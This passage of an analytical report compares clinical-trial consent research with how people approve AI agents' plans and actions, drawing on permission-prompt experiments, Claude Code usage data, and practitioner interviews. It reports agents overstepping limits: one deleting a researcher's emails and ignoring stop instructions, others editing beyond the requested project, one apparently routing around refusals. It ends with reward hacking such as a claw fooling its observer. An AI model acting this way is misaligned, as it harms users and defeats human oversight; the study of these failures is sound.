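Balash, Wu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 432 people for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, and 52 percent remembered giving at least one outside app access to their account. Of the 214 who returned for a second survey that examined their actual accounts, 67 percent had at least one such app. After looking through the list, they worried most about apps that could see personal details such as their email address, and less about apps with access to their calendars, emails or stored files.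 These answers measure concern and don't show whether people understood the access, since some may have trusted an app enough to give it their files. But MiniScope's permission requests use each service's own short descriptions of its scopes, so people approving an agent's access would rely on much the same wording.

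## What studies of informed consent found about understanding

Phone users can skip a list of permissions, but people who join a clinical trial usually go through a consent form with the research staff before signing it. The staff are supposed to explain the study's purpose, its risks and the alternatives, and participants are supposed to understand them. If people understand what they approve in any setting, they should in this one. Researchers have tested signers' understanding since about 1980, so there is far more data on it than on approvals of AI agents.

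### What signers knew

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people invited to join a trial, or of their parents. Many trials assign each person's treatment by chance, which is called randomisation. Some give one group a placebo, an inactive treatment, for comparison.

| What the person understood | Average share | 95% confidence interval |
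|---|---|---|
| They may withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

On these averages, only about half of the signers can have understood everything, even if the same people always gave the right answers. Understanding also didn't improve over 30 years. Tam and colleagues suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, but they also concede that their analysis may have been too weak to detect an improvement. (Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, published a larger update, but the journal withdrew it in *Retraction* (2025). Later papers still cite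 it.)

Scores differ between items partly because of how researchers ask the questions. Two thirds of participants understood the risks when researchers asked about them, but only 55 percent could name one. Someone can tick a box to agree that a drug has side effects without thinking of a particular one. Participants also did worse on the study's purpose and the right to withdraw when they had to answer in their own words. Tam and colleagues think open questions probably give a more accurate picture.

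Familiarity probably affects understanding too. Most people have joined something and later left it, but few have had a treatment chosen at random or expect a doctor to choose one that way. Still, the ideas people find hardest vary between studies. In *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, a 2025 study of a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer, over 80 percent of the men knew about the randomisation, but fewer than half gave correct answers about the trial's risks. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* describes a nutrition survey in western Ethiopia in which only 27 percent knew they could withdraw.

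The averages also come from different studies. Seventy-nine groups of participants answered questions about withdrawal and only 15 about placebo, so the ranking is approximate and some of the gap may reflect who took part.

A questionnaire may also test recall more than understanding. The one in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* had 12 true-or-false questions for patients and caregivers. Eleven tested facts, such as the study's purpose. Only one, on whether they were eligible to take part, required an inference, and it most resembles an approver's job. The office manager has to work out what "begins with test" means for the files on her drive, and she could repeat the rule correctly without having done that.

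### The therapeutic misconception

In the early 1980s, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues interviewed patients who had joined psychiatric trials. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, a report of a lecture he gave in 2021, describes one patient, a college-educated 25-year-old woman. Her trial compared two drugs and a placebo. She explained the three groups without prompting and added that patients would be assigned at random.

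The interviewer then asked how her own medication would be chosen. She said she had no idea, hoped it wouldn't be by chance, and suggested that each person would probably get the drug they needed. Asked what "random" meant, she correctly described a lottery. She wondered aloud whether her study worked that way and decided it didn't.

Appelbaum and his colleagues called this the therapeutic misconception. A participant who has it believes the trial's procedures were chosen for their own benefit, when the researchers chose those procedures to produce sound data. In O'Neill's terms, the woman agreed to the trial under a description that didn't fit it, although she could recite an accurate one.

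In 1987 the group reported on 88 participants in psychiatric research. Sixty percent didn't know that assignment was random, and half thought staff would adjust their dose to suit their needs. Some researchers replied that this was to be expected of psychiatric patients, but later studies found the same misconception in trials for many kinds of conditions. A cancer patient quoted in *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* had heard that a computer would make a random selection, and took this to mean that staff would enter the patient's condition and the computer would show which treatment was more appropriate.

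How common the misconception is depends on how it is defined. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, noted that 25 years of research had produced no consistent definition. About half of the trial participants who took a ten-item questionnaire from 2012 showed some form of the misconception: 35 percent about who benefits, 24.5 percent about whether treatment is tailored to them, and 15 percent about the purpose of the study. One of the questionnaire's statements is that a researcher's most important task is to make sure the research helps those taking part. People who understand how trials work might still agree because they think researchers *ought* to put participants first, so the figure of one half may be too high.

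A person can also understand what a trial is for and still get the odds wrong. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* calls this error "therapeutic misestimation". How much it matters depends on the person. For example, underestimating the chance of nerve damage in the fingertips would be especially serious for a professional violinist.

### Trials of better forms

The obvious remedy is a shorter form in plainer words. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on a 21-page form that a drug company had used in a stroke-prevention trial in 30 countries. The researchers wrote two simpler versions and randomly gave one of the three forms to each of 334 American adults, who imagined they were patients thinking of joining the trial. Participants then answered 14 questions without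 looking back at the form.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The medium form raised the average score by about two questions out of 14 compared with the long one. The short form was written as plainly as the medium one but didn't raise scores significantly over the long form, perhaps because it left out too much.

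The last row is the most worrying for anyone designing an approval screen, because 93 percent of the long form's readers felt well informed but fewer than a third knew the drug's most common risk. Similarly, Siu and colleagues found that people working with formal specifications were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Discussion improves understanding, while video seems to help less. Tam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which improved consent forms and longer discussions both raised understanding significantly, but multimedia formats did not. People may still prefer video, as participants in the rheumatology study did.

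Language can be a larger obstacle to understanding than length. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* reports a 2026 trial in which 91 people with limited English went through a simulated consent for cancer treatment. The most important fact on the form was that the treatment could not cure the disease. With an English form, 34.8 percent understood this. A bilingual form raised that to 60.0 percent, which still left four in ten who did not.

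Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, tried to correct the misconception directly. Before the usual consent presentation for an imaginary trial, half of 154 patients watched a 12-minute slideshow about why researchers randomise, restrict doses and hide who gets which treatment. All were scored on a questionnaire that runs from 10 to 50, with higher scores for more misconception. The control group averaged 30.9. The paper gives the slideshow group's average as 26.4 in its abstract and 24.9 in its results, so the effect was either 4.5 or 6 points. Only the larger effect reaches the 5 points that Christopher and colleagues had set as the smallest meaningful change.

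Doctors also use a method called teach-back, in which the patient explains the plan in their own words and the doctor corrects any mistakes. The woman in Appelbaum's study could give this kind of explanation in general but not for her own case, so the question has to be about the patient ("how will your drug be chosen?"). Trials of such interactive methods differ too much in design to be combined into one average effect.

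### Forms simplified by language models

Language models are good at making consent forms look simpler. GPT-4 cut the median reading level of surgical consent forms from 15 American hospitals from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review. But none of the review's studies of model-edited surgical forms showed that patients understood more. In a Korean study of forms for liver surgery, a model shortened the sentences and improved two readability scores, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower than before. Readability formulas measure features such as sentence length and syllable count, so a form can score better even if it has lost a warning.

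*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that over 80 percent of people who read GPT-4's summaries of cancer-trial consent forms said they understood the trial better. Self-reported understanding is weak evidence, given how many readers of the 21-page form felt well informed. GPT-4 also made errors when it added details that weren't in the original forms.

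Results are more encouraging when an AI system takes part in the consent process. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, only a few of them randomised. In one trial, patients with AI assistance understood the risks of a procedure significantly better than patients who had only a doctor's explanation. In another, on vasectomy counselling, the score for understanding rose from 6.7 to 8.8, but it reflected clinicians' impressions of what their patients understood. The review's literature search ended in February 2025, so it provides little evidence about current models.

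### Agreeing anyway

Better understanding may not change what people decide. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app and gave them a six-question quiz that required five correct answers to pass. The policy came in six designs, including plain text, highlighted text, and plain text followed by a slide recap. The recap had the highest first-attempt pass rate, 41.7 percent, but no design beat plain text by a statistically significant margin.

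In three of the designs, parents could agree to the policy whatever their score. Of those who failed the quiz, 97.3 percent agreed.

The parents were only imagining that their child wanted the app, so this result may be less damning than it looks. The software had also made them scroll through the whole policy, so they hadn't clicked past unseen text, and they had just seen the correct answers to the questions they got wrong. Many may have read the corrections and found nothing to object to, or they may have made up their minds before the quiz. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

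In the other three designs, parents who failed the quiz had to review the material and retake it, and they couldn't consent until they passed. Of these parents, 66.4 percent improved. Some of that improvement likely came from practice, since they already knew which questions they had missed.

Christopher and colleagues similarly found little connection between understanding and choice. Patients willing to join the imaginary trial had an average misconception score of 27.9, and those unwilling had 27.8. The slideshow didn't significantly change how many were willing either. Perhaps people choose on other grounds, such as trust in their doctor, or perhaps the facts they misunderstood wouldn't have changed their minds.

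### Material risk

Some courts require doctors to disclose risks that might change a patient's decision. English law used to leave disclosure largely to the medical profession, so a doctor who told patients as much as responsible colleagues would have was usually safe from liability. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider significant when deciding. Some American states still use the older professional standard. The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-centred test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), and extended it to risks that the doctor knows, or ought to know, would matter to the particular patient.

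A rare risk can be material. In the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), a surgeon operated on a woman's nearly blind right eye. The operation had roughly a one in 14,000 chance of damaging her good eye, and he didn't mention this, although she had asked repeatedly about complications. She lost the sight in her good eye, and the High Court held that he should have warned her. The same risk might not have been worth discussing with a patient who had two good eyes.

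The test gives a sensible order of priority for the office manager's drive. It is material that the rule catches customer testimonials and test certificates. If the drive has no recycle bin, that is material too. Most of the names of the 372 files she meant to delete are not. The agent's permission to delete all 9,600 files is more like the Australian case, because the agent will probably never misuse it, but the loss would be severe enough that a reasonable person would want to know.

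The rule has an important limitation here. A surgeon knows an operation's complications from earlier patients, but nobody can warn the manager about the testimonials unless the system has checked the matching files and found that some aren't test files. If the model had recognised this when it wrote the rule for matching files, it would probably have written a better one.

Fear of liability also tends to make forms longer, because omitting a risk looks worse in court than mentioning it deep in a long form. Emanuel and colleagues list preoccupation with legal protection as one reason researchers keep using long forms. The UK court recognized this danger and said that a doctor doesn't meet the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature.

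### Patients and approvers

A patient who signs a consent form permits something to be done to their own body. They can tell the doctor to spare them the details, and if they choose badly, they suffer most of the harm. The manager directs an agent that may delete the sales team's files, so she has less right to skip the details. Even if she understood the rule well, her understanding wouldn't protect colleagues whom nobody asked. Poor comprehension is therefore, if anything, a bigger problem for approvals like hers than for consent to treatment.

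Patients in a trial also have protection beyond the consent form. An ethics committee has reviewed the trial, the clinicians owe them a duty of care, and they can leave. These protections apply even if a patient misunderstood randomisation. A user who misreads an agent's plan may have no such protection unless the software provides it.

The same duties help to explain the therapeutic misconception. Doctors ordinarily choose treatments to suit the patient, so patients reasonably expect this until someone explains that a trial is different. People have no such history with AI agents, and the rates from clinical trials can't be applied here. But an approver could make the same type of error. The manager might see that the agent is requesting delete permission for the whole drive and assume someone judged that the job needs it, when in fact the storage service offers nothing narrower.

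Two findings seem likely to apply to people approving specifications for agents, because they don't depend on the medical setting. First, people feel informed when they aren't, so neither a click nor an approver's claim to understand a specification is good evidence that they read it correctly. Second, people who can repeat a rule may fail to apply it to their own case. The experiments on formal specifications suggest the same, with different readers and outside medicine.

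The remedies transfer less well, mainly because of time. Emanuel and colleagues' medium form takes 17 and a half minutes to read at an average speed. A person who spent that long on each of 20 agent actions a day would need nearly six hours to approve them. Long discussions would also take too much time, except before a rare and serious action.

Christopher and colleagues' slideshow might adapt better, since most of it explains how trials work in general. An approver could also learn once how a permission system behaves, for example that a right often extends beyond the task, and apply that knowledge to every later request. None of these trials tested whether such a lesson lasts. Repeated requests might reinforce it, because the approver sees the results of earlier approvals, or weaken it as approving becomes a habit. Consent research offers little evidence about which is more likely, because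 it almost always tests people on a single form.

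## People approving the plans and actions of AI agents: experiments, usage records and interviews

A patient usually signs one consent form before a procedure, but someone using a coding agent may answer dozens or even hundreds of permission requests in a day, most of them for similar, routine commands. Researchers have run experiments on how well people handle such requests, and Anthropic has published figures from its own product.

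### A simulated day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan compared three ways of asking for permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to finishing the plans for a trip. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for. Every action came with a plain description of the amount, recipient or data involved.

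One group approved or denied each action. Another group had help from a language model, which let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The last group wrote standing rules before the day began, telling the assistant whether to go ahead, ask first, or refuse in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

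| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average requests to answer | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model review did (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from the model review was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

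The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask me first", which postpones the decision instead of blocking the action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically. The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Approve each action | Model reviews first | Own standing rules |
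|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

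The last column leaves out people whose rules had already settled the matter, so it overrepresents those who were undecided. That can't be the whole explanation, because even when automatic blocks are counted, 60 percent of overreach actions went ahead in the standing-rules group, compared with 40 percent among people who approved each action. Fatigue doesn't explain the difference well either, because the people with the most requests approved the smallest share of overreach. Seeing the assistant ask, as they had told it to, may have reassured participants, but the experiment can't test this.

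Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Nearly everyone allowed the call to the airport, although it was outside the assigned task, and many may have welcomed the help. Excluding that call, the approval rates are 32, 40 and 61 percent, so the pattern remains.

Before the simulated day, participants had also judged two examples from each category. In 56 cases, the assistant asked a participant with standing rules for permission to do something that participant had said it should never do. Participants approved 24 of these requests. Ram and colleagues' distinction between underexpressed and indeterminate details suggests two explanations. The "never" may have been a firm wish that the participant later failed to defend, or a first reaction that changed once they saw the case. Yan did not collect participants' reasons, so the data can't separate the two.

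For private information, the rule "never" would have blocked both overreach actions and no required ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask me first". They couldn't know in advance which actions "never" would block. The four categories were also broad. For example, no single rule for "send or publish" works well for a person who wants the assistant to send an RSVP but not to announce their travels.

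Yan randomly assigned the early participants but later recruited more people only into the standing-rules group, because it was smaller. The later recruits could have differed from the others. In the original sample, the gap between the standing-rules group and the group that approved each action was larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 people in that sample had standing rules.

Yan also decided in advance which category each action belonged to, whereas a real product would need software to do this. In a separate test, a language model sorted 120 software tools. Its mistakes would have let through 14 percent of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped, and stopped 4 percent of those it should have let through. Standing rules might therefore protect people less in practice than they did in the experiment.

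### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic ran a much larger test before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

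Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the full table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and a person to approve a command before it runs would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, which suggests that an ordinary approval click adds almost no protection beyond the classifier.

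The 13.6 percent figure may not apply directly to working developers. Anthropic makes the product and published the result in the article announcing the new default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they could have reasoned, correctly, that a destructive command wouldn't hurt anyone. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful or made them concentrate on finishing the coding.

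The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell during sessions, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit probably explains part of the drop. But testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the later figure may include more of the least careful testers.

A classifier that blocked everything would score 100 percent on this test, so the share of harmless actions that auto mode blocks also matters. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. The 17 percent miss rate mentioned earlier comes from the same evaluation, which included 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what an employee had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to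 it. For example, it took one user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code.

This is the old problem of how far consent extends. The planted commands mostly didn't raise it, because they were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant.

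In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers did better than Anthropic's testers, though still not well. Twenty of the 80 volunteers saw an ordinary approval prompt with a short description of the next action. They refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45 percent) and approved 110 of 120 legitimate ones. People may well look harder when they expect to find something. Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, and judging them was the volunteers' only task, whereas Anthropic's testers were writing code and had one bad command to notice.

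The volunteers typically took 16 seconds over each decision, so most of them weren't clicking immediately. Many of the unsafe requests looked fine. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows, then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right, and even a careful reader couldn't tell from the request what the file contains.

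Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may include more of the work where such harm is possible.

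### Why a 97 percent approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests (an earlier article gave 93 percent), and it thinks many of them click by reflex. The tester study makes reflexive approval plausible, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it, because most requests are probably harmless and people should approve them.

Let *b* be the share of requests that the user should refuse, *d* the share of those that the user does refuse, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that the user refuses anyway. The approval rate is then

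1 − *bd* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

Suppose 30 requests in every 1,000 are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970, so *d* is 1, *f* is 0 and the approval rate is 97 percent. Someone who refuses 3 percent of requests at random also approves 97 percent, but catches only about one of the 30. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad, which a record of clicks doesn't show. Researchers who plant a dangerous command do know, so the test is informative despite its artificial setting.

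Users' settings are better evidence that many have stopped reviewing. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent have rules such as "any Python command", but doesn't make clear whether these percentages are of all active users or only those with a rule. At some point, 62 percent of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

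A rule that allows any Python command lets an agent do almost anything on the computer, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start any other program. Since the rule mentions only Python, someone who wrote it to stop being asked about running tests may not have realised this. Auto mode ignores such rules because they allow so much, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

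Approving one command at a time can have the same result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever the script contains. The researchers studied 290 reports about agents working with files, and user review had played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let everything run without asking. In 31, the request showed a command and gave too little idea of what it would do to the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

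Users who turn off approval requests may still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data on how users' habits change with experience. New users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Over the same range, the share of steps at which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That could be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, but it doesn't help with a deletion that takes effect at once.

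### Why people reject more plans than actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single actions. That may be right, but several other things could explain the difference.

The simplest is that a plan contains more to object to. Imagine that users have a 3 percent chance of objecting to any given step, the same as their refusal rate for single requests, and that they reject a plan if they object to any part of it. For a plan with 16 steps, the chance of rejection would be

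1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39 percent.

Real steps aren't independent and real plans vary in length, so the close match is a coincidence. But the calculation shows that people could reject far more plans than actions without reading any line more carefully.

Rejecting a plan can also be a normal part of writing one. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of whom, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft. The developers described discussing plans back and forth with the agent, asking why it had proposed two classes or a particular folder layout, and sometimes writing a piece of code to show what they meant. They did this because a design is easier to change than finished code. Rejecting a command halfway through a job, by contrast, interrupts the work and may leave it in a mess.

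People may also understand plans better than commands. A developer probably has an opinion about how a program should be organised, but perhaps none about a long shell command. Plans come up less often, so approving them has less chance to become a habit. And the people who see plans may be those who care most about reviewing them, or who give the agent harder jobs.

If users have already removed the steps they dislike from a plan, the remaining actions should be more acceptable, and a higher approval rate would be reasonable. Several of the developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, and when they reviewed the finished work they assumed it had followed the plan. Their careful review of the plan may make them less likely to notice if the agent departs from it.

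These explanations suggest different design changes. If people reject plans because they can understand them, action requests need clearer wording, but if habit is the problem, there should be fewer requests. Anthropic's totals can't distinguish between the two explanations. To do that, an experiment would have to put the same fault sometimes in a plan and sometimes in a single action.

### Whether people notice a faulty plan

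Rejecting many plans is only useful if people reject the flawed ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to complete six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those available now. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated service. The researchers had chosen three tasks with good plans and three with flawed ones. Participants said whether they trusted that the plan could lead to a correct outcome.

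The table shows the results for the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card and check the bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
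| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Participants' trust in the plans stayed between 79 and 94 percent, while success rates ranged from near zero to near 100 percent. Participants seem to have trusted nearly any plan that looked orderly. One wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement. Similarly, readers of formal specifications in one study tended to call them valid.

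He and colleagues scored people as correct if they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. The last column suggests this was too harsh on people who trusted the flawed credit card plan, which usually worked, and too generous to people who trusted the Japan plan. The Japan plan was good, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and nobody could have learned that from the plan.

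The currency plan failed because it put both exchanges in a single step, and the system could carry out only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this limit, but the plan didn't mention it, and an ordinary reader would think the plan covered everything the user asked for.

Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. The average quality of the currency plan rose from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and 10 to 13 percent of people who could edit it got a correct result. But editing made the good plans slightly worse, and the share of correct results for the alarm fell from 89–95 percent to 75–82 percent. Approving or changing individual actions helped most with the trip to Japan, because the agent's bad choice became visible only at that stage. It raised success there from about 5 percent to just over 20 percent.

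People can judge plans more accurately when they are given all the information they need. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 30 participants puzzles in which a robot moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong, and participants judged 76 percent of the plans correctly. These puzzles have no unstated details, such as a recycle bin or a one-action limit, so a patient reader can trace every step.

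Explanations raised accuracy to 88 percent. This gain is not very surprising, because the researchers wrote the explanations, which were always accurate and told participants whether the plan was right before they decided. It is more surprising that participants still got 12 percent wrong. When they could instead ask the model to rewrite part of a plan, their accuracy was 69 percent, which was not significantly different from 76 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that some participants assumed a revised plan must be better.

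Asking people to confirm steps partway through a task may also help. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming intermediate steps cut completion time by 13.54 percent compared with confirming only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. Finding a mistake early saves work because later steps can depend on it. But these results measure only speed and preference, and a person could confirm each step quickly and happily without noticing that the agent had gone too far.

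### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default, though respondents could choose more than one answer. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which may be an underestimate because people don't always notice this happening.

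Around 77 percent of these practitioners said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to allow read-only access, and more than half said they would never let an agent act with full administrative rights. If people do this in practice, approving routine requests instantly while examining deletions properly could be a reasonable approach.

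This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. The two groups were in different situations, and developers probably do take more care with their own machines. But many people also overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 73 percent said they fully understood what their agents do, while 63 percent said they had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. The same person could truthfully say both only if "fully understand" means something fairly modest.

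The interviews suggest why people who intend to check an agent's requests stop doing so. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they read nothing, then tested the result and shipped it because it worked. A third pointed out that an agent saves little time if it needs a click every ten seconds. None of them had decided that the requests were safe in general. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn that software should not treat repeated approvals as a preference. The warning applies directly to systems that derive new permissions from a user's earlier choices.

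Practitioners also control agents in ways other than answering approval requests. Half of those surveyed set limits in advance, for example by ruling out certain folders or commands. Some work in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can do little damage, and pay less attention there. One interviewee prefers to do justified deletions by hand. The clicks recorded by a permission system don't capture these habits, which may protect people better than reading each request because they still work when people are tired.

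### When agents go beyond what the user meant

Yan recounts an incident, reported by Fast Company, in which a safety researcher at Meta connected an agent to her real inbox and told it to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages without asking her and did not stop when she told it to. She therefore had no request to review, carefully or not, before the deletions began. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, and apparently no software outside the model blocked deletions until she approved them.

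In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, which the company adapted for publication, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. The user had clearly authorised cancelling one job, but the agent guessed which one.

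An approval request might have prevented this if it had shown the job's owner and start time, which would have made the mistake much easier to see. A request that identified the job by just its long identification number would have helped only if the user knew the number. In the inbox case, by contrast, the user needed a safeguard that worked regardless of what the model did.

Neither remedy exactly fits the lost Railway database or the deleted branches described earlier. Railway's customer needed a narrower credential, and the instruction to clean up branches was too vague for anyone to be sure what it covered. Cases like these become known because something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents overreach.

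Less dramatic examples may be more typical. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited the project's description. Both agents stayed within the access their users had granted. The same could have happened to a user who approved every request, because the permission covered the whole workspace and the limit to one project appeared only in the task.

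Refusing a request can go wrong in a similar way. A third interviewee turned down several requests while fixing a program with Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. It may have found a harmless alternative, which is what most users would want. But someone who refuses a command that reads a password file might be objecting to that command or to any use of the password. Pressing "deny" doesn't show which, so an agent can comply with the refusal and still do what the person was trying to prevent.

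## AI systems that satisfy the specification and defeat its purpose

Engineers who train AI systems also approve specifications. An engineer writes a scoring rule, decides it looks right and starts the training, and sometimes the system finds a way to score well that nobody wanted. This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking because training that rewards a high score also rewards whatever trick produced it. The engineer is in much the same position as the office manager, but usually has more expertise and more time to check. In each case of specification gaming, the engineer accepted a specification without foreseeing the consequence.

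### A boat, a claw and a missing database

OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts how the agent learned to circle targets that earned points and never finished the race. To catch this in advance, someone approving "maximise points" would have had to notice that a boat could keep earning points without racing.

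*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) repeats other examples from a catalogue by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind. A simulated body that was supposed to learn to walk slid along the ground by exploiting a bug in the simulator. A simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball hovered in front of it, which fooled the person watching. The claw example is the closest of these to an approval screen, because the observer's approval was the score. The observer needed to see the ball from another side, and reading a rule more carefully wouldn't have helped.

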